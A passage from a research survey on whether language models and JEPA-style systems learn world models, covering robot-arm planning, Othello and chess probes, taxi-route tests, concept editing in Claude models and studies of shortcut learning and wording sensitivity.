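Suppose the representation were a single number, the position of a gripper in centimetres, with the gripper at 2 and the target at 5. The plans "+1, +1" and "+2, +2" would end at 4 and 6, each 1 centimetre from the target. The plan "+2, +1" would end at the target, so the system chooses it, makes the first movement and observes the position again. If the gripper slipped and reached only 3, the next search would start from 3. Observing after each action keeps the plan based on the gripper's actual position,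 as far as the representation captures it.

### Results on robot arms

Assran and colleagues tested this system on Franka robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. Each arm used one camera and received no reward or practice on the tasks. Over ten trials in each laboratory, the system picked up a cup and put it in the right place 80% of the time, and did the same with a box 65% of the time. The researchers had to give the system pictures of intermediate stages as well as of the final result, so they did part of the planning.

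In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), mostly from Meta, needed only one picture of the final result. They trained models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot and ran more than 50,000 test episodes, in simulation and on real arms. Prediction error fell predictably as computing power increased, and models with lower error also planned better. In a simulated kitchen, only models with at least 2 billion parameters, trained with more than 10²² arithmetic operations, could complete the tasks that involved handling objects. Smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped what they were holding.

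V-JEPA has also passed a test that psychologists use with babies. LeCun describes showing it a video in which a thrown ball disappears. Its prediction error rose sharply at that moment, much as a ten-month-old stares at a toy car that seems to float in the air. The model had learned from video alone that balls don't vanish.

Other groups have combined JEPA-style prediction with the reactive design. *La-JEPA* (2026) compared such a policy with four others on four tasks with a Franka arm. The policy was trained only on demonstrations of the tasks, but on average it succeeded about as often as π0.5, which is built on a vision-language model and was pretrained on robot data. It did best at pushing a T-shaped block into position, while π0.5 did best at the longest task, putting two plates on a table, then a spoon on the grey plate and a fork on the pink one. In ten trials per task, *VLA-JEPA*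 (2026) also found that its system and π0.5 each picked up a banana about half the time. No system could put an object on the top shelf, because there were no shelves in the training data.

These comparisons are stronger evidence for learning from physical data than for giving up language models. LeCun asks in his slides why AI can't clear a dinner table, and the policy that came closest to doing so, by setting a table, was partly a language model.

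*From Tokens to States* (2026) points out that data for this kind of learning are scarce. A world model that predicts the effects of actions needs recordings of what the system saw, what it did and what it saw next. The paper estimates that about 10⁹ such samples exist, compared with 10¹³ tokens of text. A sample and a token aren't equal amounts of data, but the recordings also look scarce when measured in hours. RoboJEPA's collection contains 6,692 hours of recorded actions, less than half the time the four-year-old in LeCun's example has been awake.

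LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which aims to build such models for robots, factories and medicine. The company has raised $1.03 billion, according to The News' *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. It has given no date for a first model. The robot results in LeCun's slides come from work that predates the company, including V-JEPA 2. The slides also present LeWorldModel, a small JEPA trained with SIGReg and released in March 2026. In June, LeCun said that a world model of this kind can be trained on a single graphics processor and can plan simple pushing tasks in simulation, and that the method now has to be scaled up.

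### What text leaves out

If text records too little of the world, language models should know less about some words than about others. Qihui Xu and colleagues tested this in a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They asked language models to rate about 4,400 English words that thousands of people had already rated on the same scales. Some scales covered qualities such as how pleasant or familiar a word is. Others covered the senses, such as how much people experience what the word refers to by smell or touch, and movement, such as how much they experience it by using their hands or feet.

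The models' ratings matched people's best on questions that had nothing to do with the senses or movement. Agreement was lower for the senses and lowest for movement. GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learned from images, came closer to people on visual ratings than GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had not. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much besides images, so this comparison alone can't show how much of the improvement the images caused. But a gain in the visual ratings is what we would expect if the images helped.

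This is good evidence that text transmits some features of concepts better than others, but not that words such as "kick" are meaningless to a model. The ratings measure how people experience things, which a model can only estimate from what people have written, and people seldom write down which muscles they use. On Piantadosi and Hill's view, such a model still has a concept of kicking, though a thinner one than a footballer's.

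### Tasks that text was never supposed to teach

Language models have also learned things that LeCun said text could not teach. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that when you push a table, an object on it moves too, and that no language model would ever learn this, not even a "GPT-5000", because nobody writes it down. By 2023 chatbots were correctly answering what happens to the object.

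Text contained more physics than LeCun had expected, though answering a question about a table is much easier than moving one. His current examples are mostly physical tasks, such as learning to drive in 20 hours, and language models haven't done them. He has long complained that machines lack the practical skill of a house cat, so it would be unfair to say that he simply changed his standard. But his failed prediction is a reason to doubt any untested claim that a fact about the physical world can't be learned from text.

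### Whether sensors explain reference

Even a system that did everything LeCun wants might not answer Harnad's question. Assran and colleagues connected their video encoder to a language model, which could then answer questions about videos. This links the word "cup" to the vectors that the encoder produces from video of a cup. But Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about sensorimotor grounding implies that the link explains what the word refers to only if the vectors were already about cups.

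JEPA's training depends on the world, although it seems especially open to this objection because it learns by comparing its own vectors with each other. The slow copy computes the target from video, which depends on what was in front of the camera. With the robot arm, the error depends on where the arm actually went, not on a rater's opinion. Coelho Mollo and Millière look for states that training has preserved because they carry information about the world. By that standard, the robot's predictor has at least as good a claim to reference as a chatbot trained on people's ratings. Its claim is weaker than that of an agent that learned from whether it had picked up the right object, because Assran and colleagues never trained their system on whether the cup reached its place.

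Harnad could reply that he meant more than pairing words with pictures, because the ability to recognise and handle things involves the things themselves. But recognition can't completely determine what a word refers to. Somebody who can recognise water on Earth would just as readily take the liquid on Twin Earth for water.

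## Does predicting text build an internal model of the world?

Language models may have learned only a large collection of separate patterns about pushed tables, or they may have formed an implicit world model while learning to predict text.

The four views lead to different expectations. Bender and Koller argue from a definition of meaning, so their claim is compatible with any structure inside a network. The claim that models are stochastic parrots is easier to test. If a model only recombines what it has read, its output should not depend on an internal representation of the situation. Coelho Mollo and Millière's suggestion about board games requires a network to both carry information about the board and use it. If meaning lies in relations between words, the relations inside a model should match relations in the domain. LeCun expects text to leave gaps, so a model trained on it should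 fail in situations the text did not cover.

Researchers have mostly tested these expectations on games and maps because they know all the rules there and can say exactly what a network should represent.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between it and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can change many squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on each square.

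In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in lists of Othello moves. It received the names of the squares played, but no board and no rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only about once in 10,000 times. Memorised games can't explain this, because when the researchers left every game with one of the four possible opening moves out of training, the network still almost always chose legal moves in games with that opening.

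They then trained probes to predict the state of each square from the network's activations. Linear probes, which only add up activations with fixed weights, got about a fifth of the squares wrong. Probes that were small neural networks got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about a quarter when given activations from an untrained network.

To find out whether Othello-GPT used this information, Li and colleagues edited its activations until the probe decoded a slightly different board with different legal moves. The network's predictions differed from the legal moves on the altered board by about 2.7 squares on average without the edit and about 0.1 with it. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

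A year later Neel Nanda and colleagues found out why the linear probes had done badly. The probes had looked for black and white discs, but Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, and its activations distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. A linear probe reads the board well if its labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty". It gives each label c of a square the score

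s_c = w_c · h + b_c

where h is the vector of activations, and training the probe sets the weights w_c and the constant b_c. To change the square, a researcher adds a multiple of w_c to h. Since a linear probe can do little computation of its own, the board must already be present in the activations in a simple form.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 LessWrong post, argued that the network works out the state of the board using many separate rules, each covering a few arrangements of discs.

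Probes can also read facts about the world from the activations of language models trained on ordinary text. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama-2 models the names of places, people and events, and linear probes could estimate latitudes, longitudes and dates from the activations. For places around the world that the probes had not been trained on, the estimates accounted for about 90% of the variation in coordinates. Such a map could come from the statistics of words, since people often mention neighbouring cities together, and it would still be a map. But most of this evidence came from probes, so it remained unclear how much the models used the map.

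### Information that a network doesn't use

A probe can succeed by reading a number that a network does not use, so finding out which numbers it uses requires editing the activations. Suppose the activations include two numbers, u and v. Both are 1 when a square is occupied and 0 when it is empty, but the later layers compute the next move from u alone. A probe that reads v will be right every time, but setting v to 0 will not change the prediction. Setting u to 0 when the square is occupied will make the network predict moves as if the square were empty.

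Interventions can also mislead. A large edit may put a network into a state it never reaches on its own, so researchers compare it with edits of similar size that should have no effect. Changing one prediction also doesn't show that all the relevant predictions depend on a single representation. If they do, an edit that changes a disc's colour in that representation should change the predictions for every move that depends on the disc, including moves several turns later.

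### Two routes to the same corner

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) devised a test that requires no probes or edits, for any domain with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A model should allow the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state, but if the histories lead to different states, it should allow at least one continuation after one history that it rejects after the other.

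Suppose a small town has only one-way streets, and a driver starts at its southwest corner. The table lists three ways to make the first two turns.

| Turns so far | Corner reached | Possible next turn | Possible next two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, east | Market | North | North, north |
| East, north | Market | North | North, north |
| East, east | Station | North | North, east |

A model that predicts "north" after all three histories is always right about the next turn, even if it has no information about where the driver is. The differences appear one turn later. If the model allows "north, north" after the first history but not after the second, it treats the market as two different places. If it allows "north, north" after "east, east", it fails to distinguish the station from the market.

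Vafa and colleagues call these compression errors and distinction errors. One of their measures of distinction is

recall = (distinguishing continuations the model gets right) / (all distinguishing continuations)

"North, north" is the only continuation that is possible from the market but not from the station. A model is correct if it allows "north, north" after a route to the market but not after a route to the station. A model that allows it after both has a recall of 0, even though each next turn it predicts is correct.

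"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proves that a model recovers all the rules of a system if it is exactly right about which next tokens are possible in every situation, but being nearly right guarantees very little. The paper's example is a variant of the game Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that has no information about the board and always chooses a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of all possible states, because columns are rarely full.

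Vafa and colleagues then trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The networks predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. It even seemed that probes could decode the taxi's location from the activations. But by the new measures, the networks were far from recovering the street map. The map that the researchers reconstructed from the predictions contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets.

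When forced to detour, the networks often produced impossible routes, whereas a driver who knows the city can recover from an unexpected turn. Vafa told MIT News that closing just 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. The networks had learned good routes without learning a reliable map, and neither the legality of their next turns nor the success of the probes had revealed this flaw.

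### Why next-token training can miss the map

*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) argues that training a network to predict a taxi's next turn puts little pressure on it to represent a street corner as one place. This training mainly pulls the internal states for two trip histories together when the next turn is the same, and tends to keep them apart when it is different. Two taxis can reach the same corner by different routes and then turn in different directions because their passengers have different destinations, so the training tends to keep their states apart even though they are in the same place.

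Training a model to predict several tokens ahead makes it more likely to represent equivalent situations similarly. On artificial street networks with 100 intersections, Zhong and colleagues compared the model's internal states from trips with the same goal and the same next position. The average cosine similarity between these states was 0.22 after ordinary training and 0.32 when the model learned to predict four tokens ahead.

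However, this training can also lead a model to learn streets that don't exist. For example, if the data contain the routes A–C–E and B–D–E, training a simple model to predict two steps ahead also strengthens a move from A to D, which never occurs in the data, because C and D both lead to E. Zhong and colleagues reduced such errors by also training the network to match its predicted internal states to the states it later reached, which raised the similarity to 0.38. A model's failure to learn the map may therefore come from a particular training method rather than from a limit on what sequences of turns can teach.

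### Orbits without gravity

A network can also represent the states of a domain without representing the law that governs them. Vafa worked on a further study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), which tested this with planets. In the seventeenth century Kepler described the ellipses that planets follow, and Newton later explained them by a force:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained a transformer to predict orbits, and it became very accurate. They then tested how it extrapolated from a few examples of forces. A network with an internal model of Newtonian mechanics should follow Newton's law in the new cases, but when the researchers used software to search for a formula that fitted the transformer's force predictions, they got a nonsensical law.

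The network may still have had some kind of model. Predicting an orbit requires its shape and the planet's speed along it, and Kepler could describe both without knowing about the force. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) draws this distinction and describes the reason for the failure as still unclear. A shortage of examples is unlikely to be the reason, because the network was about the size of GPT-2 and its training data contained 20 billion tokens. The failure matters to anyone who wants to use a network on new problems. In the 2025 study, networks whose extrapolations were closer to the true model's also did better after further training on new tasks that depended on that model.

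### Forcing errors from chess models

A model may also look better than it is because ordinary test cases resemble its training data. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) therefore searched for positions in which chess models break the rules. They trained 24 networks, each with 86 million parameters, on six collections of games. Three collections were random games, and the other three came from strong players, chess programs or an online chess site. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest collections made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time.

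In the search, an opponent plays White and always makes legal moves. After the moves s, the most effective opponent picks the move a* that gives some illegal reply the highest probability:

a* = argmax_a max_b M(b | s, a)

M is the network's probability for a reply, a ranges over White's legal moves, and b ranges over illegal replies. The attack succeeds if the network's top reply is ever illegal, which includes declaring the game over too early.

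None of the 24 networks was reliable. The attack succeeded at least 97% of the time against every network trained on random games. In about half of the successful attacks on the ordinary network trained on 10 million random games, the network wrongly marked the game as over. In most of the rest, it made an illegal move.

The network trained to predict the next token in 16 million human games seemed much sounder, with a failure rate below 40% after openings taken from its training data. But the rate rose to 86% when Balogh and Jelasity began with 60 random legal moves, 30 for each player, so its apparent grasp of the rules had partly depended on familiar positions. Many networks also became very unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. The rules of chess don't change at that point, so passing it shouldn't affect a network that worked only from the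 current board.

Balogh and Jelasity trained half of the networks to report the board as well as predict moves. With the largest collections, the probes read almost every square correctly, but the networks made illegal moves about as often as before. In another attack, White chose moves that made the probe as inaccurate as possible. When a network trained on one of the largest collections then made an illegal move, the move was legal on the board the probe reported in only 2% to 19% of cases. Misreading the board therefore can't explain most of these errors.

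Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards their probes read play little part in most of the networks' predictions. This is good evidence about those probes, but it is weaker evidence about the networks as a whole because the probes read only the last layer, where the move is nearly determined. Edits to the board in earlier layers might still have changed the move, as they did in Othello-GPT.

### Several sets of rules in one network

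A network trained on one game might learn a board representation that fits only that game. Language models learn from text about countless domains, so it matters whether they can reuse what the domains have in common. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks of Othello-GPT's size on pairs of games chosen from four:

- **Classic** is ordinary Othello.
- **NoMidFlip** changes only the two outermost discs in a trapped line.
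- **DelFlank** removes trapped discs instead of turning them over, and lets players place a disc next to any of their own.
- **Iago** has the rules of Othello, but with the names of the squares scrambled.

Networks trained on two games represented the two boards in related ways. A probe trained on one game could edit the board of the other almost as effectively as that game's own probe. For Classic and Iago, which scrambles the names of Classic's squares, the probes had an average similarity of only 0.03. A single rotation at each layer raised this to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random probes aligned in the same way. Chawla and colleagues then fed the network games of Classic and rotated its activations partway through. Its predictions became almost perfect for the same games written in Iago's names. The representation of the board therefore did not depend on which name went with which square.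 This is hard to explain if the network only recombined strings it had read.

Classic and NoMidFlip often allow the same sequence of moves but produce different boards. Chawla and colleagues found that the network dealt with this through a few components in its fourth and fifth layers, which responded to squares where the two boards would differ. They tested these components on openings that are legal in both games, measuring the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one game. Without an edit, 48% of that probability went to moves legal only in Classic. Editing the components could raise this share to 68% or lower it to 1%, while a similar edit elsewhere in the fifth layer had no such effect.

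How well the network represented a board depended on how much doing so helped it predict its training data. A long sequence that is legal in both Classic and DelFlank almost always comes from Classic; the researchers expected at most one of 20 million random DelFlank games to remain legal in Classic beyond move 12. On long sequences legal in both games, a probe could read the Classic board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only about 67%. This pattern fits the results on taxis and chess.

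In all these games, though, the rules and the list of moves completely determine the state of the board. An ordinary paragraph rarely specifies the situation it describes that fully, so success with Othello doesn't show that a model can learn about the physical world equally well from text.

### Editing concepts in a full-scale model

The networks in these experiments are tiny compared with the models behind current agents. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) presents experiments on the AI company's commercial Claude models. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compares some of the models' internal states with the information that people can consciously report, but takes no position on whether models experience anything.

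The researchers looked for directions in the activations that make a model more likely to write a particular word, now or later. For each layer ℓ they computed

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

J_ℓ is the average effect, over a thousand prompts, that a small change in the activations h at layer ℓ and position t has on the final layer at the same or a later position t′. One direction for each token in the vocabulary can be calculated from J_ℓ. A model's activations can have a large component along the "spider" direction even when the model is not about to write "spider".

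They used these directions to test whether models reason through steps they don't write down. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed with "8". The "spider" direction was active in its middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and changed nothing else, the answer became "6". Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the answer that fit the swapped-in word 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

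Exchanging the animals took effect earlier than exchanging the numbers, by about 17% of the network's depth. If the "spider" direction simply contained some "8" and the "ant" direction some "6", both exchanges should have worked at the same depth. The model therefore seems to have used the animal to work out the number.

The model could also use one concept to answer many questions. Replacing the concept "France" with "China" changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave. In 192 tests with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the expected answer 76 times, and 101 times when the researchers doubled their strength. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, perhaps because models handle small numbers differently, or because this method finds representations of them less accurately.

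Another experiment compared what probes read with what changes the answer in an intervention. The researchers built ordinary probes for unstated concepts by averaging the activations from prompts that implied them. They split each probe into a part that matched their word directions, typically 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, and a remainder. Swapping the small part changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they held the concept's word directions fixed. Most of what these probes read therefore had little effect on the answer by itself.

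The same paper also contains evidence against the idea that a language model relies on a single internal representation of the situation for everything it does. When asked to name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 named Gabriel García Márquez. After the researchers replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French", it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so the information that guided its choice of words must have been in a part of the model that the edit did not change.

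These results make it hard to argue that large models only recombine text, because editing a concept that isn't written in the text changes several answers in sensible ways. They don't show that text prediction alone produced this ability, since commercial models also receive later training. They are also stronger evidence that models represent facts, such as how many legs a spider has, than that they represent how events change a situation, and an agent needs both.

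### What a capable agent must contain

In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues approached the question from the other direction. They asked what must be true of an agent that can reach many different goals, whatever its internal design. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions to choose from.
- The probability of each outcome depends only on the current state and the action, and doesn't change over time.
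- It is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The agent can observe the state fully.
- For every goal made up of at most n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Suppose P is the true probability that an action has a certain outcome. If n is greater than 1, the theorem states that an observer can work out an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

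|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, an observer extracts the estimate by offering the agent a choice between two goals, such as making a command work at most k times in a long series of attempts or making it work more than k times. A competent agent will pursue the goal that is more likely to succeed. By raising k until the agent switches goals, the observer can find out roughly how often the command works.

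In Lin and colleagues' example, the command turns off the lights 90% of the time, so P is 0.9. If δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.14 for an agent that can handle goals of up to 11 steps, and at most 0.045 for one that can handle 101. Agents that succeed more reliably at longer goals must therefore be more accurate about what their actions do. The theorem gives no such bound for agents with only one-step goals, and Richens and colleagues showed that these agents can do well without a model.

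The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour determines the probabilities, but not that the network stores them in a form that a probe could find or an edit could change. It would also apply to an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation. The phrase "contains a world model" therefore overstates the result. The theorem also does not show that any existing agent meets its conditions. The taxi networks could plan ordinary routes but failed on detours, as one would expect from a system that handles only some goals well.

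Full observation is an especially strong assumption for an agent that works with files. Even with a perfect model of how disks behave, it would still have to check whether a particular disk was full.

### What result would decide the question

Researchers have mostly run the different tests on different networks. A decisive experiment would run them together on a large base model, in a domain such as a file system. It could use pairs of command histories that leave the same files in the same folders by different routes, along with pairs that leave different files but make the same next command likely. If the model tracks the state of the file system, its predictions for long series of later commands should agree within pairs of the first kind and differ within pairs of the second kind wherever the difference in files affects what comes next.

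Researchers could then edit the part of the activations that seems to represent one file's location. The model's predictions should change for the contents of the old and new folders, and for the result of opening the file at its old address. Its predictions about other files should stay the same. The same should hold after command sequences too strange to have appeared in the training text.

If a model passed, the claim that it only recombines text would no longer be credible for file systems, and Coelho Mollo and Millière would have evidence that the model uses the information its states carry. Bender and Koller could still deny that its output had meaning. If the edit changed the folder listing but not the result of opening the file, or if the predictions failed after unusual commands, the model would have only a set of partial representations. The results on taxis, chess and the Spanish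 passage make this the better guess for now.

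## What models follow when wording and meaning conflict

Researchers can find out what a model's answers depend on by editing its activations or by editing the question. Editing the question works even on commercial models, whose activations outsiders can't see. The answer should stay the same if researchers change the wording but keep the meaning, and it should usually change if they change the meaning but keep the grammar or the familiar look of the question.

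Researchers test models on cases where wording and meaning conflict to find shortcuts, which are surface features that predict the right answer in the training data without being the reason it is right. In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen found one in models that judge whether one sentence entails another. In the training data, a sentence usually entailed a second one made up of the same words, so the models tended to accept that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor". Training did little to correct this, because a model that only compared words would mostly give the same answers on the training data as one that understood the sentences.

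### One sentence pattern for each kind of fact

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, deliberately put a shortcut into training data. They collected pairs of names from Wikipedia, such as Paris and France, for 17 relations, including place to country and work to genre. For each relation they chose one grammatical template, a fixed sequence of parts of speech, and used it for every training sentence about that relation. They kept the wording neutral, so each sentence conveyed only that the two things were somehow connected. The templates for countries and genres therefore differed in grammar but meant much the same.

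The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open family of language models, on 21,606 examples and then asked the models to complete sentences worded in five ways. The wordings for each fact included versions of the template for its own relation and versions of a template for another relation. The table shows how often the largest instruction-tuned model, which has 13 billion parameters, answered correctly.

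| Prompt | Example from the country relation | Own relation | Another relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training words | "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | "Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | "Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | "Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 0.13 | 0.24 |
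| Paraphrase with new grammar | "One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and" | 0.84 | 0.50 |

When sentences kept the training words but switched to another relation's template, the largest model's accuracy fell by 0.54, from 0.94 to 0.40, although the meaning hardly changed. Accuracy fell by 0.51 in the 1-billion-parameter model and by 0.41 in the 7-billion-parameter model, so the largest model relied on the template at least as much as the smaller ones.

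But the sentences didn't name the relation, so the template was the models' main clue to which fact the researchers wanted. In one test, the 7-billion-parameter model had to complete a sentence about Catalonia. The expected answer was "Spain", but throughout training the sentence's template had been used to say what kind of thing something is, and the model answered "province". This counted as an error, though it was a sensible answer given that training. The experiment is good evidence that models learn to connect grammar with subject matter, but weaker evidence that they prefer grammar to meaning, because the meaning of these sentences left the answer open.

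The result for antonyms is also hard to interpret, because the average score combines prompts that reverse the meaning with prompts that may not. One prompt reverses it by replacing "typically pairs with" with "rarely connects to". Another describes something that lacks a detachment from France, which is, if anything, connected to France, so "France" may still be the right answer.

The best-known example from this work is the question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the grammar of "Where is Paris located?" A model answered it with "France". According to an MIT News article by Zewe, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, models often gave the correct answer even to complete nonsense. In the fine-tuning experiment they seldom did. With random words, the largest model's score fell to 0.13 and the scores of the instruction-tuned smaller ones fell to 0.24 and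 0.22. The largest model did slightly better when the random words followed another relation's grammar, the opposite of what we would expect if grammar alone produced the answers. The name "Paris" may also be enough to suggest "France", whatever words surround it.

### GPT-4o and Llama 4

Shaib and colleagues also tested models that they had not fine-tuned. They used tasks from FlanV2, a training collection that presents each task through a fixed set of templates. For each item, they sorted the templates by whether the model answered correctly with them, and then reworded both groups. When GPT-4o classified tweets as positive, negative or neutral, it scored 0.69 on synonym versions of the templates that had worked and 0.36 on synonym versions of those that had not. It scored 0.50 on the random-word versions of both groups.

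Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 on both groups of synonym prompts for tweets. On an entailment task it scored 0.84 and 0.81, and Shaib and colleagues take this to mean it had memorised answers rather than relied on grammar. Its eight tweet scores are all consistent with fractions with a denominator of six or nine, which suggests the test had very few items.

The way Shaib and colleagues sorted the templates weakens their result for GPT-4o. A model that has failed with one wording will probably do worse on a close variant, whether the cause is the grammar, an unclear phrase or something else. The researchers also call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 "speculative", because they couldn't confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

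### The same problem in other words

Two earlier papers made this kind of test well known. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems and found that models' accuracy varied between versions. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as saying that some kiwis were smaller than average, lowered accuracy by up to 65%. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that are good evidence of understanding when a person answers them correctly. A person who can define a haiku can usually recognise one, but a model may define it correctly and still fail to apply the definition.

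The models in those papers are now old, but later ones are also sensitive to wording. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on chains of statements about what is in front of or behind what. Reordering the statements changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 percentage points. Fully rewriting them, while keeping the answer the same, lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by another 9.1 points and the newer GPT-5's by another 11.2.

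Average accuracy can hide this sensitivity. When the researchers added irrelevant statements to the problems, GPT-5-mini's overall score hardly changed, because 14.8% of its answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% went from wrong to right. Researchers have to compare the model's answers to both versions of each problem to see the effect.

Models released in 2026 can also react very differently to two wordings of one instruction. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026) gave agents an instruction about records that concerned a direction they weren't planning to take. With the original wording, Claude Opus 5 followed it in all 40 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 37. When the instruction instead described a direction "not currently in your plan", Opus 5 followed it in only 7 runs, but Fable 5 followed it in all 40. A different rewording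 had the reverse effect, with Opus 5 following it in all 40 runs and Fable 5 in only 5. The researchers had committed in advance not to generalise from these strings. Still, it is hard to attribute the failures simply to unclear wording, since each rewording was clear enough for one of the models.

### Walking to the car wash

A question can also look like a familiar one while its meaning requires a different answer. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts a Mastodon post in which a user asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. He reported that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking. Walking is usually right for such a short distance, but in this case the car has to get there too.

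*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue et al., 2026) introduces a test of 1,145 such questions. Each contains numbers that suggest a calculation and an obstacle that makes the calculation pointless. For example, someone wants to carry water in a slotted spoon, use a lighter 50 metres underwater, or pay with a photograph of banknotes. A model passes only if it points out the obstacle and doesn't then produce a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of 12 models, with 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%.

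These percentages don't show how often the models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote questions until a strong model failed them and kept the ones that worked best. But the types of failure are informative. GLM-5.1 recognised the obstacle and carried on with the task anyway in 44% of cases, and avoided the trap in only 27%.

Small changes to the prompt can help a great deal. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the developers of an interview-coaching product review their earlier experiment on the car-wash question. Requiring a model to state the goal of the task before answering raised the share of correct answers by 85 percentage points, while supplying background information raised it by 30. The developers think stating the goal helps because it brings up the requirement that the car be at the car wash. They began the work because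 their product answered "drive" when other systems answered "walk", but they now correct their account to say that the follow-up used a different prompt from the product's.

### The vegetarian's cheeseburger

Contradictions in stories test whether a model connects a sentence with what came several sentences earlier. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2026), de Langis, Öncel and colleagues used 25 pairs of short stories, 18 of them from a psychological study of reading. In one story Mary has been a strict vegetarian for ten years, and in its partner she has never worried about her diet. Both stories use the same sentence to say that she orders a cheeseburger and fries, so a model can tell which story contradicts itself only by connecting that sentence with the earlier description.

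The researchers tested six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models. All six gave the order a lower probability in the contradictory story. Probes of the activations at the end of that sentence distinguished the two versions of a story in 80% to 96% of cases. But when the models were asked to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, most of the ratings barely differed between versions. Qwen2.5 7B gave the coherent stories an average of 6.63 and the contradictory ones 6.61. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with averages of 6.47 and 4.61. The reasoning models didn't solve the problem, and they sometimes objected to harmless details, such as a character who exercises before and after his walks.

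The activations may mostly reflect how unexpected the cheeseburger order is, rather than a contradiction that the models detect but don't report. Registering that the order is unexpected doesn't require working out who the vegetarian is. A third version of the stories suggests this. In it another character, Joan, has overheard a conversation about a vegetarian and wrongly assumes that it was about Mary. The cheeseburger is still surprising after all the talk of vegetables, but it no longer contradicts anything. Probes told this version from the contradictory one in at most 64% of cases, and at about chance level in the smaller models.

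De Langis and colleagues also found that the models were more sensitive to events that clash with a setting, such as rain in a desert, than to people acting out of character. A reader can recognize rain in a desert as odd from general knowledge, but can learn that Mary is a vegetarian only from the story. Human readers spent about the same time on both kinds of sentence, 1.97 and 1.91 seconds on average, but the original study wasn't designed to test whether they were equally sensitive to both. The models are small or old by current standards, and nobody has yet run the test on the strongest commercial ones.

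### Following a rule exactly

A model counting identical letters has almost nothing to guess the answer from. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave models increasingly long strings such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many items each contained. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. A system that added one for each item would have no such limit, and its accuracy would not depend on which letter it was counting.

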